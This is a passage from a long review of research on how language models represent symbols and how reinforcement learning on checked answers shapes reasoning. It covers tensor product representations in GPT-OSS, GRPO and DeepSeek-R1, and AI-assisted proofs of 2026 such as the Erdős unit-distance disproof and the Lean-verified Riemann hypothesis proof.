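Every probe did best with the real meanings. The largest probe lost the least in both versions, which makes sense because a larger probe can do more of the translation itself. The last column is not an entirely fair comparison because four of the five instructions now turn the robot, up from two, which makes its state harder for any probe to follow. Swapping left and right keeps the difficulty the same, and the differences there are only 1.7 to 5.9 points. Small differences are expected in that case, since a probe can often get the swapped state by mirroring the real one. The control is good evidence that the network's activity contains more than a list of instructions, but it does not show how much of an 82% score comes from the network and how much from the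 probe.

The network could also have memorized final states from its training text. That text never showed where a robot ends up after fewer than six instructions, yet the largest probe got the position right in 93.3% of cases after one instruction and 74.9% after five. A network that tracks the robot step by step and makes occasional mistakes would produce such a decline. Jin and Rinard also found signs of memorization. The linear probe's accuracy on the robot's direction jumped from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, the shortest length in the training examples.

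They did not edit the network's record of the robot's state, so their results don't show whether the network relies on that record when choosing the next instruction. They cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers made such an edit in a network trained on transcripts of Othello games. The network had an internal record of the board, and when the researchers changed it, the network continued with moves that suited the changed board.

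### Why order needs more than a sum

The robot's state is a short list of facts, but most symbolic work also depends on how the symbols are arranged. For example, 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same three symbols but have different answers.

Many studies treat a network's activity as a sum of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each concept present. Suppose the vector for 4 is (1, 2) and the vector for 7 is (3, 1). They add up to (4, 3) in either order, and the minus sign adds the same vector each time, so a network that stored subtraction problems this way could not tell 7 − 4 from 4 − 7.

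McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem with tensor product representations, a method that co-author Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. The method represents each element, called a filler, and its position, called a role, as vectors. It pairs them by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table of products, and then adds up the tables for all the pairs.

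Let the vector for "first" be (1, 1) and the vector for "second" be (1, −1). For 4 − 7, leaving out the minus sign, the calculation is:

```
4 in first place      (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 1)     1   1

2   2

7 in second place     (3, 1) ⊗ (1, −1)    3  −3

1  −1

sum for 4 − 7                             4  −2

3   1
```

For 7 − 4 the same steps give the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the two questions now look different. The original numbers can also be recovered. For 4 − 7, the number in first place can be found by multiplying the entries of each row by those of (1, 1), adding the two products and halving the total. The first row gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for 4. Doing the same with (1, −1) gives (3, 1), the vector for 7.

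McCoy and colleagues' full formula is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for one filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and Σ adds up the tables. W is a grid of weights that turns the sum into a list as long as the network's own, and b is a fixed list added at the end. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, W turns a table of 5,000 numbers into a list of 2,880. The mixed numbers look like noise to a person, but they still encode the order of the symbols.

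### Running GPT-OSS on the formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method for testing whether a network's activity has this structure DISCOVER. The researchers first choose possible fillers and roles. Training then finds the vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's activity on many examples. Finally, the researchers replace the real activity with the formula's output and let the rest of the network run. If the network still gives correct answers, the formula has kept everything the network needed.

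They began with small networks that reverse a list of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The formula reproduced the behaviour of ten such networks with at least 99.98% accuracy when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. It failed when all letters shared one role, so that only their identity counted. Roles based on each letter's neighbours also did worse than positional roles, although there were 729 of them against 21, so the success of positional roles is not explained by a larger number of adjustable parts.

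The researchers tested GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. They hypothesized that the model's activity at each token represents that token and all the earlier ones, each with its role. They defined the roles through their own analysis of each task. One role in arithmetic, for example, is roughly "the second number, negative, after a plus sign". They replaced the model's activity for every token of the question, in all 25 layers, and left only the activity for the fixed instructions and worked examples unchanged.

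With the formula's activity, GPT-OSS scored within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. The largest gap was in arithmetic. The table gives the model's normal accuracy and, in the last column, the result of a harder test of the formula.

| Task | Example | GPT-OSS, normal activity (%) | Formula, two unfamiliar pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | over 96 | 43 |
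| Logic | choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76 | 94 |
| Code | give the output of a short list function | over 96 | 100 |
| Passive voice | turn an active sentence into a passive one | 94 | 100 |
| Tense | turn a past-tense sentence into the present | over 96 | 100 |
| Questions | turn a statement into a yes/no question | over 96 | 100 |

The harder test was necessary because the formula can fit a network that doesn't represent symbols separately from their positions. Such a network might have unrelated vectors for "4 in first place" and "4 in second place", as if they were two different symbols, and the formula could fit each vector separately. McCoy and colleagues showed this by building a network that stores an unrelated vector for every pair of symbol and position, which the formula fitted very well. When they left some pairs out of the fitting and tested the formula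 on examples that contained them, it failed completely on this network, because the vectors for the other pairs don't help to predict the missing ones.

GPT-OSS passed this test in logic, code and language. The figures in the table come from examples the researchers used to tune the method, with simpler and more uniform questions than before, but the formula also did far better than chance on separate test examples with more unfamiliar pairs. GPT-OSS failed in arithmetic, the task with the most familiar rules, so the evidence for systematic symbols is weakest there. With two unfamiliar pairs, random placement of the two numbers would be right half the time, and the formula was right 43% of the time. The questions used only single digits, so GPT-OSS may have learned a separate vector for each digit in each place, which would take little capacity.

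The method also struggled with small networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order. The best roles the researchers tried for an ordinary transformer reached 87.1%. The order of the input letters does not matter for this task, and a formula that ignored it did fairly well.

### Moving one symbol

Replacing all the activity at once does not show whether GPT-OSS uses the separate pairs, so the researchers edited individual pairs. Because the formula is a sum, they could subtract one pair from the model's real activity and add another. For example, they replaced the 3 with an 8 in the activity for −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked in 97.8% of cases, and swapping the places of two numbers worked equally often. In code, they could change a letter in a list (99%), change which function the program called (95%) or move a letter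 from one list to another (95%). The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

Edits also worked on grammar. The researchers moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, and GPT-OSS continued as if it had read the new sentence. This might only have moved the adjective a few words along, so they compared two such moves:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
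- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, but between different grammatical positions. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would work on the other. Matching edits worked in 94 to 100% of cases. Swapped edits mostly worked in fewer than 10%, but in up to 61% for some sentences with relative clauses ("the professor who advises the ambassador"). So GPT-OSS uses grammatical positions, perhaps mixed with some information about word order.

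Editing a symbol's own token was nearly enough to change which symbol was present. Edits that moved a symbol succeeded much less often unless the researchers also edited the later tokens. Information about structure seems to be spread across the text, which may also be why Dalton's attempts to switch carries in Olmo-3 failed.

These results are much better than those of the carry experiments, but 90.3% is still lower than a program would achieve. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are close to being symbol systems, but not quite. Their best evidence comes from a separate network that they trained to reconstruct a whole sentence from the activity at its full stop. Using activity from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, this network reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences exactly. Using the formula's version of the same activity, which it had never trained on, it reconstructed 96%. They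 suggest that the real activity is a noisy version of the symbolic structure, and that the formula removes the noise. A model like this would follow rules most of the time but make occasional mistakes, as the models did in long sums.

### What a variable is for

A program's symbols have a purpose as well as a position. This loop finds the total of a list of prices and the highest price:

```
for price in prices:
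    total = total + price
    if price > best:
        best = price
```

In 2002 Jorma Sajaniemi, a psychologist of programming, proposed classifying variables by their roles. The classification has eleven roles, including the gatherer, which accumulates values (such as `total`), and the most-wanted holder, which keeps the best value so far (such as `best`). A variable's role depends on what happens to it over time, whatever its name. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) looked for these roles in five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

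The researchers wrote rules that label variables automatically and applied them to 126,926 files of real code. To test the probes, they paired each variable that has a role with a similar one that lacks it. The probes gave the right variable the higher score in about 91% of comparisons. Replacing the variables' names with neutral ones lowered this by less than two percentage points, so the models were not just using names like `total`. But much of the information can also be found in the text of the code. For most-wanted holders, a classifier that saw only short strings of characters from the code scored 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50, and the probes scored 0.95.

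The researchers then edited the code so that a variable lost its role. In the loop above, deleting the `if` line would make `best` hold the latest price instead of the highest. Probes scored the original above the edited version in 81 to 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the text classifier. But in a yes-or-no test, the probes still classified 68 to 71% of the edited variables as having the role. They seem to respond partly to code that resembles a search for the highest value, whether or not it is one.

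The probes' accuracy also depended on where in the text the researchers measured the activity. At the variable's name the probes were close to chance, while at the end of the statement they compared the two versions correctly in 79 to 92% of cases. A language model reads from left to right, so at the word `best` it has not yet read what the program will store in that variable.

Editing the models' activity was much less successful than reading it. While the models wrote solutions to short Python exercises, Vasson and colleagues kept pushing the activity in the direction linked to a role. In one case, a program that always returned 0 became one that found the most frequent item and passed all three tests. In another, a correct program that looked for a piece of text inside a longer one became one that checked whether the two were equal, and it failed two of its three tests. The edits often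 changed the roles in the finished programs but made the programs less correct. When the researchers counted only changes that came with passing tests, they found no clear advantage over pushing in random directions.

This is a cruder edit than moving one symbol in a question, so it may miss structure that the models use. But it is a good example of information that is present in a network without proof that the network relies on it.

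### From stored symbols to a procedure

The successful edits in GPT-OSS are consistent with more than one description of what the model stores. If a network recorded only positions from the left, a formula that counted from both ends would fit just as well, because it includes the simpler formula as a special case. McCoy and colleagues accept this, and add that their formula also includes several other ways of coding symbols as vectors. They claim that the model contains some structure from this family. People also supplied the roles, which in arithmetic even specified which operators had come before. This limits what the fit can prove about how the model itself divides up a question, though a badly chosen set of roles did fail in many of the tests.

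A more important gap is that the formula describes how GPT-OSS stores the question but not how it calculates the answer. The formula adds one term for each symbol, so for 7 + −6 × 3 it has terms for the 7, the 6 and the 3 but none for −18, the product that the procedure needs next to reach −11. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow.

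A well-organised code also doesn't guarantee that a model can handle new combinations. Earlier experiments found that networks that had seen a word such as "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues think that networks may develop systematic codes only for combinations they have seen in training. For example, a simple network that looks up a stored vector for each word might have vectors so regular that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in training, the network would have no useful vector for it.

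In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) offer a philosophical account of what else to look for. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three levels. At the lowest, a model connects different descriptions of one thing. At the next, it connects things into facts about the world. At the highest, it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them, as the small modular-addition network did.

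They say that a pattern of activity represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour and the model's use of it explains the model's success. Their example is a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and its strongest responses are to that bridge alone. When Anthropic's researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge. By this standard, the symbols in GPT-OSS count as representations, since changing one changes the answer in the right way. The robot's state can be read from the network's activity, but nobody has edited it to test whether the model uses it. The variable roles have so far failed tests of whether the model uses them.

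The highest level suggests an experiment for arithmetic. For 7 + −6 × 3, researchers would look for a state in the model that stands for −18 and appears after the model has read −6 and 3. Changing that state to −12 should change the answer from −11 to −5, and the same kind of edit should work for numbers not used to find the state. Researchers could also change the operation and keep the numbers the same.

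Finding that mechanism would still not show how much of the model's arithmetic depends on it. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorised text and rough shortcuts in the same network. They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a particular task, instead of whether language models as a class understand. To find out, researchers could disable the candidate mechanism and measure how many answers go wrong, then restore it and disable the rest. Nanda and colleagues did both with their one-layer network, but "the rest" is much harder to define in a model with billions of parameters.

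## Training on checked answers instead of human text

The averaging argument is about models that imitate people, and pretraining does produce such a model. Reinforcement learning on checked answers then trains the model on its own attempts, so nobody has to write a good solution for it to copy. A program checks the attempts, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key, running the code on tests, or going through a proof step by step.

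### Rewarding the right answer

Pretraining lowers the prediction loss, whereas this kind of training raises the expected reward. For one problem,

expected reward = p(y₁) × r(y₁) + p(y₂) × r(y₂) + …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are all the texts the model could write, p(y) is the probability that it writes y, and r(y) is 1 if y passes the check and 0 if it fails. The sum is therefore the probability that an attempt passes, and training raises the average of this probability over many problems.

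Suppose that 99% of people solve a certain kind of problem by a tempting wrong method and 1% by the right one. The prediction loss is lowest when the model copies these shares, but its expected reward is then only 0.01, and sampling at a low temperature would reduce it further. The expected reward is highest when the model always uses the right method. If each round of training on the reward doubles the odds of the right method against the wrong one, the right method's share rises from 1% to 24% after five rounds, 91% after ten and 99.7% after fifteen.

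Real training doesn't double the odds so neatly. A widely used algorithm called GRPO has the model write a group of attempts at the same question and gives each one a score:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If one attempt in 16 passes, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to raise or lower the logarithm of each attempt's probability in proportion to its advantage. The prediction loss uses the same logarithm, so the model is still fitting text. In effect, it learns to predict its own successful attempts, and the checker's results determine how much each attempt counts.

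If all 16 attempts fail, each one's score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If success requires a method that the model uses 1% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups. If the model practically never uses the method, it happens in nearly every group. Much of the dispute about this training concerns this limit.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

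*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, skipping the usual stage of training on example solutions. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. Fixed rules rewarded attempts for a correct result and for following a required layout that separated the reasoning from the answer. The researchers called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

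DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started to write "wait" much more often before reconsidering a step. Accuracy jumped again when the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

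A model that had learned only to match its sources scored 15.6%, and training on checked answers raised its score fivefold without showing it any new worked solutions. This is strong evidence against applying the averaging argument to finished models. It doesn't show where the methods came from, because the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure lets the pretrained model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones.

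### Does it add ability or draw it out?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models by giving them many attempts at each problem. It measures pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, and after reinforcement learning it always solves the first and never the second. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 50%, because the original model would almost always solve both problems within 100 attempts.

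Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models they started from overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The pretrained model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and sometimes makes it lose a few of those solutions.

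Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by looking inside the models. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as verifying a result or backtracking. For each kind, they looked for a direction in the pretrained model's internal activity that would make it take such a step. They then had the pretrained model write the answer, and used the reasoning model only to determine when to push the pretrained model's activity and in which direction.

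Pushing the pretrained models' activations in chosen directions at only 5 to 12% of tokens recovered, on average, about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning across four models. The largest pretrained model solved 69.5% of the school math problems in GSM8K without the pushes, 95.5% with them, and 97.2% after reinforcement learning. Pushes in random directions made the results worse. The same method recovered only 11% of the gain for four models trained by distillation, which uses another model's written solutions. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could also reflect a weakness in their method.

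In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 120 AIME problems. The pretrained model wrote the text but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Forcing the pretrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone. So much of the improvement came from how the model started, and most of the rest came from a few later choices.

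Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that favours whole answers with a high probability under the pretrained model, much as a low temperature favours high-probability tokens. It helped on easier problems but brought no consistent gain on the AIME. On hard problems, the checker therefore supplied information that the pretrained model's probabilities lacked, even if the model could already produce the useful steps.

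Some trained models may also do better because they finish their answers before running out of tokens. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the reasoning models they started from, using physics and mathematics problems. Where the original model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing in time. Where it had enough tokens, the trained model was right more often on problems that both could solve. Problems that the original had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of those successes held up on further attempts or a closer reading.

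This is good evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability, at least in the small and medium-sized open models studied. But "draws out" can understate the change. A model that finds the right method once in a hundred attempts, and can't tell which attempt was right, does not have a procedure in the sense of reliably giving the right answer. If training raises that to 95 in a hundred, the model has gained what most users would call an ability, even though it sometimes found the method before.

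### Problems the pretrained model never solves

Training would clearly have produced a new ability if a model learned to solve problems that it had failed before, however often it tried. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based such problems on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A typical puzzle is to accept only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in the training text. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

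Rewarding only perfect programs from the start taught the model nothing, as follows from the arithmetic of GRPO. Rewarding the share of tests that a program passed led to some early progress, but this soon stalled with almost no perfect programs. Sun and colleagues then switched to rewarding only perfect programs. For about 450 steps fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, then accuracy rose abruptly, and the final model solved every test puzzle. They call this abrupt rise grokking, after the late jump in small networks that learn modular arithmetic.

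## New theorems, and whether proving is understanding

The factory puzzles Sun and colleagues used were new to the model, but the people who wrote them could solve them. In 2026 AI systems answered mathematical questions that nobody had been able to answer, so there was no human solution to copy. People still posed the questions, wrote the mathematics the models trained on and sometimes guided the work. How much they contributed varied widely between results.

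### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you draw n points on a sheet of paper. A 10 × 10 grid with neighbours one unit apart has 180 such pairs. If you shrink the grid until five steps make one unit, it has 268, because a point can now have partners five steps away in a straight line and others three steps across and four steps up (3² + 4² = 5²). Bigger grids offer distances with more combinations like this, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids, and that for any ε above zero there would be fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough.

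In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjecture by finding better arrangements of points. Most mathematicians had assumed the conjecture was true and had tried to prove it. The model used algebraic number theory to answer a geometry question about points on paper, and OpenAI's researchers said the two fields were as far apart as marathon running and pole vaulting, according to 南 (2026), in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, a Chinese news report.

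Quanta Magazine describes the proof as a "one shot" result, and Bubeck told the magazine that the model did not use Lean. OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Even this summary runs to more than 75,000 words. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about them, stressed that people took part throughout the research. He attributed the success to the model's persistence in exploring directions that a human researcher would have judged not worth more time. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, said that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

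### Ten problems in one announcement

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerns a group of people in which every two are joined by a line in one of k colours, and how large the group must be to guarantee that some three people are joined by lines of a single colour. The answer is six people for two colours and 17 for three.

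For larger k, mathematicians had only rough bounds. Suppose 2ᵏ people each get a different string of k zeros and ones, and the colour of the line between two people shows the first place where their strings differ. Each place holds only a 0 or a 1, so three people can't all differ from each other in the same place, and no single-coloured triangle appears. The answer is therefore more than 2ᵏ. A better scheme builds on the way five people can avoid such triangles with two colours, and gives a bound of 5 to the power k/2. For ten colours, that raises the bound from 1,024 to 3,125. Both bounds grow exponentially, and many people thought the answer did too. OpenAI's result is that the answer grows faster than any exponential.

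Gowers writes in a blog post from that August that he had worked on the problem long before and did not necessarily expect to see it solved in his lifetime (Gowers (2026), *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). Another of the ten solutions was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite list can imitate any finite part of it as closely as you like. Nobody had known whether every group is sofic. Several published papers had proposed ways to construct one that isn't, so here the model could draw on human plans as well as human theorems.

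Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September. In October it released 377 further results, most of them from a single prompt, according to the same paper.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude's proof took far more human guidance. The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson explains it with a random model in which each whole number x above 1 has a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The model predicts about 78,630 primes up to a million, and there are in fact 78,498. For primes up to n, the hypothesis implies that the gap between the predicted and actual counts never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. Riemann linked the gap to the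 places where the zeta function equals zero. If all the zeros that matter lie on one line, the gap is as small as he hoped, and any zero away from the line makes it larger.

Before November, an AI system had already proved that these zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. This limits the gap to roughly n^(7/8), so for n = 10²⁴ the limit is about 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says that human experts had unpacked that proof, unlike other recent ones. Claude had also tried the full problem and failed, but the attempt produced a new result. Anthropic had two of its own mathematicians, including Alpöge, examine that result.

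*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which divides the credit between him and Claude. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a toy problem, and he steered the work towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example starts from Stepanov's older proof of a similar statement, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That proof relies on counting how many times over a polynomial is zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new argument replaces this count with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. He says there were tens of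 such moments.

The timeline in his letter runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Marcus concludes that no current AI could have produced the proof alone, because Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and chosen the direction. That is a fair description of this proof. But the only detailed account of who contributed what comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who credits Claude with more of the ideas than a technician would contribute.

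Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files. Williams thinks its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages.

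The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions for checking the proof without reading its code. The formal statement has to match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, which experts had already confirmed for the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The code has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. It has to prove that exact statement, which two separate programs confirmed. The proof must not exploit a fault in Lean itself, so volunteers ran it through several independently written checkers. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

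On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it also passed every check. The earlier proof was therefore more than 200 times longer than it had to be.

### A fixed list of questions

Famous theorems are a selected sample, because companies announce successes and rarely list the problems their models failed on. A test with questions fixed in advance would avoid this. Suppose physicists wrote 50 research calculations, each with a single unpublished answer, and a model got nearly all of them right.

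Such a score would be hard to reconcile with the averaging argument. A system that reproduced the typical work of physicists would make mistakes about as often as they do, and it could not have memorized unpublished answers. A low temperature can remove mistakes that people make independently, but the model would also have to get a long series of steps right in a combination that nobody had written down. The evidence would be even stronger if the model disagreed with some of the physicists' own answers and turned out to be right.

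Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence that a model can choose what to calculate. If a question is well defined and has a single answer, a physicist has already turned a vague problem into a precise one.

### Why so many counterexamples?

Gowers noticed in August that the most famous problems AI had solved were almost all solved by examples rather than proofs. These include the unit distance problem, the coloured lines, the non-sofic group and the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that an AI system had disproved. He doubts the natural explanation, that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples, partly because nobody can say exactly what a counterexample is.

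The obvious definition is an object that lacks a property which every object of its kind was supposed to have. But Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, and this can be written as

there is an N such that every odd n ≥ N is a sum of three primes

By the definition, N is then a counterexample to the claim that infinitely many odd numbers are not sums of three primes, but nobody would describe Vinogradov's theorem that way. Gluskin proved a result in 1981 about how different two geometries can be. It says that there is a positive constant c such that, for every number of dimensions n, there are two n-dimensional spaces at least c × n apart on a certain scale. Its logical form is almost the same as that of Vinogradov's theorem, yet every mathematician would call it an example. Gowers explains the difference by which part of the proof is hard.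 The whole difficulty of Vinogradov's theorem is making three primes add up to exactly n, whereas it is trivial to give Gluskin's spaces n dimensions and hard to make them far apart.

Whether people call something a counterexample also depends on whether they had good reason to believe the statement it refutes. Gowers doubts that many experts firmly believed that every group is sofic, so he would call OpenAI's non-sofic group a first example, though OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample.

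He also rejects the idea that models are especially suited to statements of the form "there is an x such that", because nearly all mathematics involves searching for something with a required property. Proving a universal statement may require finding a stronger statement that suits induction, or an intermediate property that links the assumption to the conclusion. A model that was good at every kind of existence question would therefore be good at proofs too.

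Models certainly have wide knowledge and speed, and Gowers suggests that these favour problems best approached by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. Experts' reactions support him to some extent. The experts were often amazed at first, but decided on closer inspection that the method was not very novel and that a specialist with a small hint could have found it. Gowers lists eight ways of finding an example. Some suit a model, such as trying the standard examples one by one, or picking an object at random and showing that it probably works. Others need what he calls "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. One of these is to start with a vague object and make it more specific as the proof requires.

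Finding a proof takes judgment about which steps to try, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the argument. Suppose that every step has ten plausible continuations and only one is right. An argument of six steps has a million possible paths, which a computer could try, but one of 20 steps has 10²⁰, which is far too many. A mathematician who can rule out eight of the nine wrong options at each step has only 64 paths to try for the six-step argument and about a million for the 20-step one. So a fast search program without this judgment beats people on problems with short proofs but fails on those with long ones.

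When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, the model often proposed approaches that sounded good until he thought about them. It also kept claiming to have reduced his question to a narrower one, which he no longer found encouraging after the fifth time. He sees reasons why models might be slow to develop a sense of which approaches are promising. Published proofs leave out the dead ends that came before them, and a system that can explore many dead ends has little need to avoid them. He still expected models to overcome this problem quite soon.

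The Riemann hypothesis result came three months later and is a proof by any ordinary standard. A counterexample would have been a single zero off the critical line. The hypothesis also illustrates Gowers's point about logical form, because it is equivalent to the statement that there is a constant C for which the gap never exceeds C × √n × ln(n). That statement begins with "there is", but finding C is not the hard part. Gowers's observation that AI's best theorems were weaker than its best counterexamples was true in August but out of date by December. His explanation has held up better, though it needs some adjustment.

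### Recall, search and checking

Sceptics can explain all these results without assuming that the model reasons much. In their explanation, it recalls techniques from its training text and tries a great many combinations, and a checker rejects the failures. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval is a version of this. He called the unit distance result a sign of "wondrous times", but he objects to the theory that the models reason step by step, and success alone does not answer that objection.

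Recall of whole answers explains some early successes. Gowers (2026) points out in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that when AI systems first began to solve Erdős's problems, many of the solutions were already in the literature. In the same post he describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro producing PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. The model that solved the unit distance problem cannot have recalled the answer, because the experts believed the opposite, but it could well have recalled the techniques. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, and knowing which to combine is a large part of their skill.

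Search is harder to assess because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. Bloom's remark about persistence fits a wide search, as does Zador's comparison, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by looking further ahead than any person could. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, adds that as far as anyone can yet tell the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had said in March that such a problem would probably require either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields.

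Blind search cannot have produced the Riemann proof, however. Even the short version has 76,000 lines, and there are far too many possible arguments of that length to try them all, so something must have discarded nearly all the bad options early. Alpöge did part of this at the start by choosing the direction, which fits Gowers's view that people supply the nose for promising ideas. But Claude proposed the length of the chain of theta lifts, and if Alpöge's account is accurate, by the end Claude was making good choices faster than he could. People wrote or tuned the rules that chess programs used to judge positions, but Claude acquired in training whatever it used to judge a line of argument.

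Lean certified the Riemann proof, and Alpöge says that he and Claude produced the formal version in addition to finding the arguments. Bubeck says that the unit distance proof involved no Lean, so the model had to detect or avoid its own mistakes. Training on checked answers may have taught it to do so. Even when a checker is used, a person or a model still has to propose the correct steps, because the checker can only reject bad ones.

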